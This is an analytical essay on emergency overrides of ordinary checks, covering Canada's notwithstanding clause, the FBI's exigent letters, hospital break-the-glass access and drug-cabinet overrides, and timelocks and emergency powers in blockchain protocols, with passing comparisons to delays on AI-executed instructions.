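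The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), an advocacy group that defends the clause, says people have overstated the political damage from using it, because some governments won re-election after using it repeatedly. Leonid Sirota, a law professor who calls the clause "ugly", also notes in Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026) that Quebec's voters re-elected the government that passed Bill 21. Voters weigh many issues at once, so re-election does not prove that an override loses no votes. But it shows other premiers that a government can survive using the clause, which makes them more likely to try it.

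Using the clause before a court rules also does a government less political damage, because no court has told voters that it violated anyone's rights. Courts could still declare that the law violates rights, but perhaps too late to matter. The Supreme Court ruled on Bill 21 more than seven years after Quebec passed it. By then, voters had re-elected the government and the legislature had renewed the override.

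## The FBI's emergency letters for telephone records

From 2003 to 2006, a unit at FBI headquarters bypassed the usual checks by sending a two-sentence emergency form letter that asked a telephone company for call records. Few people outside the unit had seen the letter, and the FBI's own lawyers first read it in May 2006, more than three years after the unit began sending it. Canadian legislatures, by contrast, can use the notwithstanding clause only by passing a statute, so their opponents find out at once.

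### The ordinary channel and the lawful exception

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars phone companies from giving the government customer records, with some exceptions. The records in this case showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

In a terrorism or espionage investigation, the FBI could demand telephone records with a national security letter. No judge had to approve the letter, but a supervisor, two senior managers and a lawyer did. One of the managers also had to certify that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation. In a criminal case, agents normally used a grand jury subpoena.

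The law also let a company hand over records voluntarily in an emergency if it reasonably believed that an "immediate danger of death or serious physical injury" justified doing so, and the FBI did not have to send a subpoena later. In March 2006 Congress loosened this exception, so that a company needs only a good-faith belief and the danger no longer has to be immediate. Formally, the company decides whether an emergency justifies handing over the records the FBI asks for, but in practice it often knows only what the FBI tells it.

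The unit's "exigent letters" (urgent letters) followed neither route. The fullest account of them is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). Glenn Rogers, the unit's first permanent chief, told the Office's investigators that the letters were for "rapidly moving events" that needed immediate attention, not for threats to life.

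### How a New York form reached headquarters

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI's New York office brought in a fraud analyst from a phone company, known publicly only as Company A because its name is classified. The analyst could search the company's records from a desk inside the FBI. At first, federal prosecutors worked in the same office and could issue subpoenas quickly. In November 2002, after the prosecutors had moved out, agents began giving the analyst exigent letters as "placeholders" and sending the subpoenas afterward.

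Several of these agents then helped set up the Communications Analysis Unit at headquarters, and a Company A analyst moved there too. The unit copied the New York letter almost word for word. In all but 17 of its letters, the FBI claimed that it had already submitted subpoena requests to federal prosecutors, but in most cases it had not.

The wording suited New York's criminal investigation, but the new unit worked mainly on terrorism intelligence, where the usual tool was a national security letter. As a support unit, it could not open an investigation or sign such a letter, so it had to rely on whichever FBI office wanted the records to send the paperwork later.

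| Year | Exigent letters from the unit | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, from March | 70 | A Company A analyst joined the unit |
| 2004 | 323 | Employees of Companies B and C joined; FBI lawyers learned of the letters in December |
| 2005 | 294 | In April a lawyer told the unit to use them only when a request could not wait |
| 2006, to November | 35 | The inspector general began asking about them in May |

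The 722 letters covered more than 2,000 telephone numbers, according to Glenn Fine, then the inspector general (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, 2010). FBI staff outside the unit sent at least 76 more letters.

### How many letters had an emergency behind them

Some of the letters concerned bomb threats, kidnappings and a plot to set off explosives. Fine told Congress that the FBI had used some of the records to assess the most serious terrorist threats of those years. But he found that many of the letters did not involve an emergency.

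Nobody can say exactly how many of the letters involved real emergencies, because the people who signed them did not record their reasons. When the FBI later reviewed 2,222 numbers from exigent letters, it kept the records for 57 of them, about 3 percent, on the ground that the circumstances had met the legal test for an emergency. That figure understates the share of real emergencies, because the reviewers considered an emergency only if they found no other ground for keeping the records.

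In one letter, the FBI sought the phone records of reporters at *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* for a leak investigation. The agent on the case said he had not told anyone that there was an emergency. Federal rules required the attorney general's approval to seek reporters' records, but nobody had obtained it. The records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years.

Over time, the unit also began requesting records without a letter. It asked for records on more than 3,500 numbers this way, by e-mail, by telephone, in person or on sticky notes. In one 2006 operation, which concerned a dead terrorist, it listed 48 numbers in exigent letters and requested records on another 397, almost all without letters. The operation's supervisors said it was not an emergency.

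Staff also asked for "sneak peeks", in which a company employee looked up a number and described the calls, or let an agent read the screen. One senior counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room." The Company C employee said sneak peeks made up about half of the unit's requests to him.

### Why people kept signing

Three supervisors signed nearly half of the 722 letters. Most signers told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that they had assumed lawyers for the FBI and the phone companies had approved the wording. Of 29 unit employees the investigators interviewed, all but two had little or no experience with national security letters, and the supervisors among them had received no training on the rules. Colleagues introduced exigent letters to them as the normal way to get records. Hospital staff also drift from rules in this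 way.

Three other supervisors questioned the letters. They said Rogers told them to carry on, though he did not remember the conversations. Another supervisor said he knew the reference to subpoenas "did not make sense", but signed because he feared an attack if he responded too slowly.

The phone companies could have refused the FBI's requests. On his second day in the unit, the Company B employee told an FBI analyst that she would need a national security letter. She was "stunned", and a supervisor explained exigent letters to him. His own manager then told him to hand over the records, as long as the paperwork followed. A Company A analyst, who often did not know why the FBI wanted the records, said "it wasn't my place to police the police." Company staff also attended the unit's meetings and happy hours and had FBI e-mail accounts.

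Company employees sometimes wrote the letters themselves and gave them to FBI staff to sign. One employee had made a desktop shortcut to the form. Some supervisors signed after they had received the records, when it was too late for anyone to refuse the request.

In October 2006 Company B added its own check. Its employee began stamping each letter with the legal definition of an emergency, and would not release records until someone from the FBI had initialed the stamp. He received 13 more letters in the next four weeks. Either these were real emergencies or FBI staff were willing to initial the stamp without one.

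### Missing paperwork and blanket letters

The unit did not have to keep copies of its letters, so the inspector general had to subpoena the phone companies to find out how many there were.

In early 2005 an analyst in the unit built a database to track requests and the paperwork still owed. She told colleagues that it was "a way for us to cover ourselves in case anyone starts asking questions." They found it cumbersome and refused to use it, and the new unit chief, Bassem Youssef, let it drop. The unit then depended on the phone companies to tell it which paperwork it still owed them.

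Youssef pressed his staff to clear the backlog, with little success. Between January and September 2005, the unit obtained paperwork for only about a quarter of the requests on Company B's list. Supervisors in the unit explained that agents elsewhere in the FBI lost interest once they had the records. By mid-2006, the unit owed paperwork on more than 900 numbers.

The FBI's lawyers made matters worse. They tried to speed up the paperwork that followed each letter, although the law did not allow the FBI to take records first and send a national security letter later. When one of the lawyers finally read the form in May 2006, she changed it to promise a national security letter instead of a subpoena and told the unit to use the new version.

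That year counterterrorism officials signed 11 "blanket" letters to cover records that the FBI already had. None of the letters disclosed this, though the FBI had obtained some of the records more than three years earlier. Some letters listed hundreds of numbers, and three included numbers from ordinary criminal cases, for which national security letters are not allowed. When FBI lawyers later tried to document the reasons for some of the blanket letters, the head of the team responsible for the operation refused to write that there had been an emergency.

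### The FBI's reply and the 2014 follow-up

One headquarters unit sent most of the letters, but it was working for field offices and senior officials across the FBI, who wanted quick answers and seldom asked how the unit got them. *FBI's use of Exigent Letters* (Caproni, 2010), the FBI general counsel's statement to a House subcommittee, described the letters as the practice of that one unit.

The FBI also argued that a substantial number of the requests had met the legal test for an emergency. That may be true, but the lawful exception already let companies release records at once when lives were in danger, with no paperwork afterward. The exigent letters made a difference only in cases that were urgent but not life-threatening, for which Congress had provided no faster way to get records.

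After reading a draft of the 2010 findings, the FBI argued for the first time that the law let companies hand over certain records voluntarily even without an emergency. The Justice Department's legal office agreed that the law allowed this in some circumstances. Fine replied that the FBI had never relied on this authority when it requested the records, and warned that it lacked the controls Congress had attached to national security letters. The FBI said it had no current plans to use the authority in full.

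The FBI banned exigent letters in March 2007, trained its staff and moved the phone company employees out of its offices. It then reviewed 4,379 numbers from the exigent and blanket letters. It deleted the records for 739 numbers, found none for 288 and kept the records for the rest, issuing new national security letters for 1,800 of them. The inspector general thought this was a reasonable way to deal with a problem the FBI had created. For about three quarters of the numbers, though, the FBI kept records it had obtained by skipping the ordinary process.

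The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2014) found that the FBI and the Justice Department had fully carried out 8 of the 13 recommendations about exigent letters. Some of the rest concerned training. The FBI's compliance with the rules for national security letters had improved substantially, which the investigators credited largely to new software. Besides closing the exigent-letter bypass, the FBI had made its ordinary channel easier to use, because the software fills in standard details and sends each letter through the required approvals in order.

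### Emergency surveillance with a court deadline

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 handles emergencies differently. It covers wiretaps and other electronic surveillance, which intrude much further than call records. Officials normally need an order from a special court before they start. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance at once, but someone must tell a judge at that time, and the government must apply for an order within seven days. Officials must still prove everything they would have had to prove in advance.

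If the court refuses, the government cannot use the material as evidence. It also cannot use or share what it learned about Americans without their consent, unless the attorney general finds that the information indicates a threat of death or serious harm.

| Route | Who must agree | Condition | What happens afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security letter | Several FBI managers and a lawyer | Relevance to an authorized terrorism or espionage investigation | The FBI keeps a record and reports totals to Congress |
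| Lawful emergency disclosure | The phone company | Danger of death or serious injury | No further legal process |
| Exigent letter | Whoever in the unit signed it | None in writing | A promised subpoena or letter, often late or missing |
| Emergency surveillance | The attorney general | An emergency, plus the usual grounds for a court order | A court decides, and a refusal generally bars use of the material |

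The main difference is that an agent who never sent a promised subpoena still had the phone records, whereas officials who miss the seven-day deadline must stop listening and generally cannot use what they heard.

The deadline grew from 24 hours in the original act to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. The court hears only from the government and approves nearly all applications, so officials rarely face the penalty. The court also relies on what officials tell it. Fine's office checked 37 applications connected to telephone numbers from exigent letters and informal requests, and found five misstatements in sworn declarations. FBI staff had told the court that information came from national security letters when it had come from an exigent letter, a conversation or another informal source. The Justice Department considered the errors immaterial but reported them to the court.

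### Criminals who fake emergency requests

Phone and internet companies still release data under the emergency exception, and criminals exploit it by posing as police officers. They send requests, often from hacked police or government e-mail accounts, claiming that someone will die unless the company sends a customer's details immediately. They can use the details to harass, defraud or blackmail that customer. In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent such requests in 2021.

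In November 2024, the FBI warned companies that criminals were discussing and selling this method more often on online forums. It advised them to look for doctored signatures and logos, to check that the laws cited fit the agency making the request, and to remember that criminals use urgency to discourage scrutiny.

The exception is vulnerable because the company needs only a good-faith belief that there is an emergency, and a convincing lie can create that belief. Company B's stamp would not help, since an impostor would initial it too. The company would do better to call the police department on a number it found itself and ask for the officer by name. The call might delay a genuine request by a few minutes, but it can expose a fake one even when the request comes from a real police e-mail account.

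## Overrides in hospital records and drug cabinets

Unlike the FBI's emergency letters, hospital overrides usually leave an automatic log, so researchers can calculate the bypass rate.

Some hospital overrides open a patient record that the software would otherwise keep closed. Others release a drug from a locked cabinet before a pharmacist has checked the doctor's order. In both cases, the person using the override is the one who declares that it is needed.

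### Break-the-glass access to patient records

Hospital software normally shows a patient's record only to the staff treating that patient. Its access rules cannot cover everyone who will need the record, such as a doctor who finds a stranger unconscious. Break-the-glass access, named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass, lets a clinician open the record anyway. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the usual conditions are that the clinician gives a reason, the software logs the access and someone reviews it afterward.

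Most safety-critical systems, such as those that run railway signals or banks, refuse access when in doubt. Hospital systems allow it, because a doctor who cannot see a patient's history may do serious harm. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, describes two ways around the ordinary rules in Norwegian hospitals. Emergency access is for real emergencies, while a general exception covers lawful, everyday needs that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. To use the general exception, the user typically picks a reason from a menu. The health sector's code of conduct, which *Fact sheet 14* explains, requires hospitals to follow up every use of emergency access as a departure from normal procedure.

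The best-known study of these exceptions, *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006), examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and found that staff used the exceptions too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021), reports that staff opened about half of 100,000 records this way, and that about 45 percent of users did so.

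Hystad cites another count by Rostad, which covers eight hospitals in central Norway over one month. Staff used the general exception 54,096 times, or for 17 percent of all record views, and emergency access 67 times. The 17 percent is compatible with the review's figure of one half, because the review counts a record if even one view of it used an exception, and many people may open the same record during a hospital stay.

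The logs also showed what staff needed the exception for. Rostad proposed adding six reasons to the menu:

- referrals from other doctors
- requests from other hospitals
- questions from patients and their relatives
- requests from insurers, lawyers and complaints bodies
- outpatient visits
- patients whom the administrative system had registered wrongly, so that the software refused access even though they were lying on the ward

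All six are routine hospital work. Staff used the exception because the ordinary rules did not match how hospitals treat patients. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access rules should follow the course of a patient's care.

There were also too many exceptions to check for abuse. At five minutes per case, a reviewer would need less than six hours a month for the 67 emergency uses, but the 54,096 general exceptions would take about 4,500 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 30 people. The reasons in the log were little help because most were stock phrases from the menu or too vague to test. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo where the exception accounted for about 15 percent of opened documents, a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason.

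Hospitals therefore mostly made spot checks, checked access to the records of well-known people and answered patients who asked who had read their files. Oslo University Hospital tried software that searched for unusual patterns. It analyzed 7.3 million record views and gave 150 of them an especially high score, and the hospital referred 29 to managers. The software had probably missed a great deal, since between 13.6 and 17.6 percent of staff in two Norwegian surveys admitted to having read confidential information without a professional reason.

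### Why Australia's bypass rate is lower

Australia's national My Health Record system holds online summaries of health information for about nine in ten Australians. Patients can set a code to keep healthcare providers out of all or part of their record. A provider can override the code when there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, or to the public.

In March 2019 providers used this emergency function 205 times, up from 80 in July 2018, according to Australia's national audit office (ANAO). That was about 0.1 percent of all accesses, compared with 17 percent for the general exception in Norway. But the Australian system blocked hardly anyone, because every registered organization involved in a patient's care could open the record by default, and only 0.1 percent of records had an access code. A low bypass rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people respect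 the check.

Providers rarely used the override, and most of the uses were mistaken. The patient had set a restriction on the record in only 8.2 percent of these cases, so in the rest the provider had nothing to override.

Use continued to grow, and in 2022 providers used the function 6,557 times, or about 550 times a month. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), then surveyed 300 doctors' clinics and pharmacies that had all used it that year. In its report, *Handling of personal information* (2024), 65 percent of those who answered the question said they had not used it. Only 28 percent recorded each use, and fewer than 13 percent reviewed their access logs. More than 63 percent gave no reason that matched the legal test for an emergency, though many of these thought nobody in their organization used the function.

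The regulator's guidance, OAIC's *My Health Record emergency access function*, says that emergency access should rarely be needed and that misuse can bring civil or criminal penalties. With about 200 uses a month, the agency that runs the system had few enough cases to review each one, which the Norwegian hospitals could not have done. It asked providers to explain every use, but ANAO found that some never replied and that some replies suggested a possible breach of the law. The agency had not reported any of these cases to the regulator.

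### Overrides at drug cabinets

An automated dispensing cabinet is a computerized, locked store of drugs on a hospital ward. Normally, a doctor enters an order, a pharmacist checks it for problems such as a wrong dose, and the drug then appears under the patient's name on the cabinet's screen. An override skips the pharmacist's check, and hospitals decide which drugs nurses can take this way.

Hospitals have used automated dispensing cabinets since the 1990s, and the cabinets can make care safer. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 studies in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*. In one Australian emergency department, the rate of errors in selecting and preparing drugs fell from 1.96 to 0.69 percent after the cabinets were installed.

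One study in the review, Paterson and colleagues (2022), tested whether overrides save time in an American emergency department by comparing when patients received each drug with when the pharmacist approved the order. In about 27 percent of the overrides, the approval had come through by the time the patient received the drug, so the override saved no time. In the other 73 percent, the patient got the drug sooner, though that does not prove that the patient needed it sooner.

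Jung and colleagues trace overrides to queues, unclear rules and late orders. Nurses in Qatar gave similar answers when researchers asked how to improve their drug cabinets. The most common request, from 60 nurses, was to stock every drug the hospital used, and 55 wanted the pharmacy to enter prescriptions faster.

### The 2017 death at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was improving after being admitted to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, with bleeding around the brain. She was due to have a scan on December 26, and a doctor ordered a sedative, Versed, to help her through it. RaDonda Vaught, an experienced nurse who was also training a new colleague that day, went to the drug cabinet to get it.

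Vaught typed "VE" into the search box and did not find Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which unlocked a much larger set of drugs, and typed "VE" again, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. This time the search returned vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those needed to breathe. She took it and injected Murphey, who died the next day.

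*The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a bulletin from the University of Florida's hospital system, UF Health, lists several later chances Vaught missed to notice the mistake. Vecuronium is a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. The cap on the vial warned of a paralyzing agent. The radiology department had no scanner to match the drug to the patient, and Vaught left without watching how Murphey reacted.

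Vaught admitted the error. The hospital did not report it to regulators, although the law required it to, and the death certificate listed natural causes. The case became public only after an anonymous caller told federal officials about it in October 2018. Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide the following February and treated the override as a central part of her alleged recklessness.

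Vaught told the state nursing board in 2021 that an upgrade to the hospital's record software had caused constant delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around them. "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day," she said, adding that nurses could not get a bag of fluids without an override. At her trial, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution agreed that all the nurses were having delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death. Vanderbilt would not say whether overrides had been common.

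Both accounts could be true. Nurses who have used an override every day for months are unlikely to stop the week engineers fix the software. A delay did not cause this override, since the order for Versed was already in the cabinet under its other name, but the habit may still have mattered. In a hospital where overrides are rare, a drug that fails to appear gives a nurse a reason to stop and check the name. If drugs fail to appear every day, the nurse will probably blame the software and press the override. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the scan was too urgent for her to call the pharmacy.

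On March 25, 2022, the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The nursing board had already revoked her license. A state investigator testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the state did not punish the hospital. UF Health, which thinks the prosecution was wrong, argues that Vanderbilt lost the chance to look for faults in its own procedures because it did not report the death.

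### What brings override use down

When the ordinary channel is slow, nurses turn to overrides because they can see that a patient is in pain, while the pharmacist's check prevents harm only occasionally and out of their sight. Nearly every override also ends well, so staff have little reason to think of it as dangerous. In interviews with 17 frequent users of the exception at Rikshospitalet, about half called it irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

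Making ordinary access faster reduces the need for overrides. Norwegian hospitals have been moving to rules that open a record automatically when the patient is on the ward, has an appointment or has a referral waiting. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* suggests that such rules would save staff considerable time now spent unblocking records. But Hystad found that staff in a hospital group that already had the new rules still often needed exceptions. They complained of too many keystrokes and too few reasons on the menu, and some felt that they were doing something illegal.

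Shorter lists of override drugs limit the harm an override can do, even if nurses use overrides just as often. After a death involving a cabinet, Taylor and colleagues (2022) recommended removing paralyzing drugs from most cabinets and making nurses type five letters of a drug's name. Either measure would have made Vaught's mistake much less likely. Even three letters would have been enough to distinguish "Versed" from "vecuronium". Lists can also grow, as happened when pharmacists at one American hospital simplified their override settings. The number of settings they had to maintain fell from 5,600 to 541, but the number of drugs on the override list rose from 80 to 106.

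Asking for a reason does little if the answer has no consequences, as the Norwegian menus showed. Rhodes and colleagues (2019) proposed that the nurse choose the medical reason first and that the cabinet then offer only drugs for that purpose. A nurse who chose "sedation for a scan" would not see a paralyzing drug. Choosing a reason carelessly would usually produce the wrong list rather than a dangerous drug.

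Regular review of the logs can show which drugs nurses override most and where orders arrive late. A rising bypass rate is a useful warning sign here, as it could be for delays on AI-executed instructions. Repella and colleagues (2022), who sought to reduce overrides in an emergency department, recommended this kind of review, regular changes to the override list, discussion of the data between departments and more training for nurses. Jung and colleagues' summary of the project gives no figure for how far overrides fell. There is therefore stronger evidence about why staff use overrides than about how much any one remedy helps.

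Monitoring can also deter staff from reading records they need. In a 2008 Norwegian survey, 5.1 percent of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the log would show it. A hospital that investigates every exception may discourage snooping, but it may also lead some doctors to treat patients without the full history.

### A 2026 design for narrower emergency access

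Break-the-glass access often opens most of a patient's record, although a doctor treating a severe allergic reaction has no obvious need for notes on an old knee operation. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose a system that opens only the parts relevant to the emergency. It works in four steps:

1. The clinician logs in, identifies the patient from a biometric such as a fingerprint, and connects medical devices that measure signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.
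2. Fixed rules decide from these measurements which emergencies the patient is having, for example a cardiac arrest or a lack of oxygen. There may be more than one.
3. A table that medical experts have agreed in advance links each emergency to categories of past care. The system issues a digital pass that names the clinician, the patient, the permitted categories and an expiry time.
4. The database releases only records in those categories, and the system logs the use of the pass.

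The clinician now needs measurements to support the claim of an emergency and can no longer trigger the override on their word alone. The patient's privacy settings do not affect the decision, so a forgotten restriction cannot block treatment.

Muslim and Grégoire tested the design on artificial records of 500 and 1,000 items:

| Emergency | Items released out of 500 | Items released out of 1,000 |
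|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 110 | 145 |
| Lack of oxygen | 100 | 146 |
| Stroke | 85 | 114 |
| Cardiac arrest | 84 | 116 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 73 | 89 |
| Low blood sugar | 35 | 45 |

The system withheld between 78 and 95.5 percent of each record, but the test did not measure whether a doctor would have needed any of the withheld information. Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner for an old heart condition arrives after a car crash. The trauma team needs to know about the drug, but will see it only if the table links trauma to heart care and somebody labeled the old record correctly. Some emergencies, such as a poisoning in its first hour, may not show up in the measurements yet. A hospital would probably still need a wider override for such cases, and would have to monitor how often staff used it.

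The design would also have made little difference to most of the exceptions in the Norwegian logs, because staff needed those mainly for routine work, such as referrals and outpatient visits, that doesn't involve an alarming heart rate.

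## Emergency powers over time delays in blockchain protocols

In a blockchain protocol, software carries out an approved instruction automatically, often within seconds, and usually nobody can reverse it. This leaves little time to catch a mistake, whereas a nurse who overrides a drug cabinet may notice one while carrying the drug to the patient. Developers have therefore deliberately added delays and had to decide who may skip them. Their experience is a close parallel to placing a delay on AI-executed instructions.

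A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, so no single company controls it. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also store programs that hold money and move it according to fixed rules. A protocol is a set of these programs that offers a service, such as lending or currency exchange. In many protocols, people who own the protocol's tokens vote on changes to it, usually with one vote per token, and there are no managers in the ordinary sense. The industry calls such a group of voters a DAO, short for decentralized autonomous organization.

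### How a timelock works

A timelock is a delay that software enforces between the approval of an instruction and its execution. Once a vote passes, anyone can read the instruction during the delay, and people who dislike it can take their money out before it takes effect.

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then records the results there, has one of the longest procedures. Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets out the steps for changing the network's software:

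| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Trial poll (recommended) | 1 week |
| Notice before voting opens | 3 days |
| Vote | 14 to 16 days |
| First waiting period | 8 days |
| Confirmation of the result on Ethereum | About 1 week |
| Second waiting period | 3 days |

The whole process takes at least 42 days. The two waiting periods come after the vote so that the losing side can move their funds off the network before the change takes effect.

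A delay this long is a problem when the software has a fault or a thief is draining its funds. Protocols have dealt with this in different ways, and four episodes between 2021 and 2026 show what can go wrong with each.

### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Beanstalk was an Ethereum protocol that issued a token meant to be worth one dollar. Its emergency path allowed a proposal to take effect after one day if two-thirds of the voting power supported it.

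In April 2022 an attacker used this path to take about $182 million. The attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine but would hand over the protocol's assets. After the one-day wait, the attacker took out a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* puts the loan at $1.04 billion. The loan gave the attacker a two-thirds majority for one transaction, which was long enough to pass and execute the proposal. The attacker repaid the loan and kept a profit of $76 million, according to the security firm Halborn.

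Beanstalk's emergency path was vulnerable because it measured voting power at the moment of execution instead of at an earlier checkpoint, as Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains. Its designers required a large majority, assuming that this would reflect wide agreement, but anyone who could borrow enough money could obtain one for a few seconds. Arbitrum avoids this by recording each holder's votes just before voting opens, so tokens borrowed later do not count.

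The one-day wait should have been a second safeguard. Halborn thinks the proposal went unnoticed, but the developers' account suggests they saw it and did not understand it. "We thought it was very strange," they told users afterward. The proposal had no majority during that day, so it may have looked like an oddity that would fail. A timelock that starts after the decisive vote gives better warning than one that runs before it, because people know the instruction will take effect unless somebody acts.

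A firm had audited Beanstalk's code but said the attacker exploited a different version from the one it had checked. The developers disputed this.

### Compound's seven-day wait

Compound, a lending protocol, had the opposite problem. It had no emergency path for the part of its software that failed.

Compound rewards its users with its own token, COMP. On September 29, 2021, a change to the rewards took effect after a vote of 729,781 to 0. An error in the change let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. By that night, they had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*.

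Nobody could stop the payments, although everyone could see the fault. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, wrote that there were "no admin controls or community tools" to turn off the distribution, NewsBTC reported. Compound's developers had deliberately handed control over changes to token holders. The review, vote and timelock were meant to stop anyone rushing malicious code through, but they also meant that any repair would take at least seven days, as Blockworks explains. Leshner denied that decentralization was to blame.

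Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that within hours, a member proposed switching off the rewards until somebody found a lasting solution. Voters supported the proposal, but the member withdrew it on October 6 because it would have broken several outside services that relied on collecting COMP. A different fix took effect on October 8, nine days after the error.

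By mid-October users had returned about 163,000 of the wrongly claimed tokens and still held about 200,000, worth some $60 million at the price on the first night. Together, the returned and unreturned tokens were more than twice the number claimed by that night, so most of the loss came while the repair was waiting.

The delay did some good even here, because it gave people time to find the flaw in the first repair. If Compound's developers had been able to install any patch at once, they might have installed the flawed one. A narrower power, only to stop the payments, would also have disrupted the outside services, but that disruption would have been temporary, whereas many of the tokens were never returned.

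### Balancer's expired pause powers

Balancer runs shared pools of money that people use to trade one token for another. Its designers included a power to halt trading and set it to expire.

According to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, the people who held the emergency power in the early days could only pause the system and had no control over users' funds. They were a handful of insiders in different time zones, so that one of them would always be awake. The power expired, normally six months after Balancer released the program that created a given type of pool. After that, nobody could pause those pools, so users no longer had to trust anyone not to misuse the power.

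The sunset had already proved costly in 2023, when a hacker attacked another type of pool. *Payload PR*, a proposal that Balancer's token holders considered in 2024, says that a pause on all the affected pools could have prevented every loss, and that the pause power over version 5, the main type of pool then in use, had already run out. It proposed a version 6 with a pause power lasting four years, until February 2028. Balancer adopted version 6, but nobody could add a pause power to the existing version 5 pools, and many users left their money in them.

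On November 3, 2025, an attacker exploited a rounding error that both versions shared. Monitoring software triggered the emergency controls within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause had stopped trading, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. AMBCrypto reported that this protected $19.3 million. Balancer could do nothing for the version 5 pools. It explained that many of the pools under attack were years old and therefore "outside the pause window" (Dolor, 2025, *$20,700,000 in Crypto Recovered*). Other thieves then copied the attack, and the security firm BlockSec attributes this partly to the lack of a pause.

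The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* (2025) reports a theft of more than $128 million, of which various groups recovered about $28 million. Balancer's own post-mortem puts the theft at $94.8 million. By either figure, the attacker took several times as much as the working pauses saved.

Unlike American national emergencies, which can be renewed each year, Balancer's emergency power had a time limit that could not be extended. The software enforced the limit exactly, even when the danger was obvious.

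A sunset makes most sense when the danger is likely to pass. A war or an epidemic usually ends, but an undiscovered error in a program that nobody can change is as dangerous in its third year as in its first, and the money at risk may have grown. The case for a sunset also depends on how much harm someone could do by misusing the power. *Payload PR* warned that somebody might coerce the people in charge into pausing pools for years and then stop anyone else from unpausing them. Trading would stop, but users could still withdraw their money, so the harm would be real but much smaller than losing the money.

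*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) recommends letting a pause power expire only after the protocol passes a safety test, such as a mathematical proof that the code is correct or a long period in which rewards for finding errors turn up nothing serious. The first test is much stronger. Balancer's pools had run for years before anyone exploited the rounding error, so the second test might have ended the pause power just as its fixed expiry date did.

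Balancer's newest version lets anyone open a paused pool for withdrawals, so a pause can no longer trap users' funds. Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* also describes a longer buffer period at the end of the pause window, which lets an existing pause continue for up to six months. Without a buffer, developers who found an error on the last day of the window would have only one day to fix it before the pool reopened.

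### Arbitrum's elected council

Arbitrum gives its emergency powers to a Security Council of 12 people. Token holders elect six of them each year, and the constitution advises against electing more than three people from the same organization.

Nine of the council's 12 members must agree to any action. In an emergency, the council can install new software or take other steps "with no delay", skipping the 42-day process. The constitution allows this only in "a true security emergency" and requires the council to publish a full report afterward explaining what it did and why. The council can also approve routine changes, but these must go through the waiting periods. The council itself decides whether there is an emergency, so nine members can remove the delay by agreeing that there is one. Token holders can vote to reduce or abolish this power, and can remove a member early if five-sixths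 of the votes cast support it.

On April 18, 2026, thieves took about $292 million in tokens from Kelp DAO, another protocol. Early findings pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Some of the proceeds, 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency) worth about $71 million, were at an address on Arbitrum. About two days after the theft, the council moved them to an address that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can unlock.

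Sources disagree about the date of the freeze. The council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), says it acted at 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on April 21. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported the freeze at 12:26 a.m. Eastern time on April 21, about 23 hours before the time in the notice. DailyCoin's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same hour as the notice but dates it to April 20, which must be right. It was already April 21 in Coordinated Universal Time, which blockchain records normally use, so the notice probably combined an Eastern hour with a universal date.

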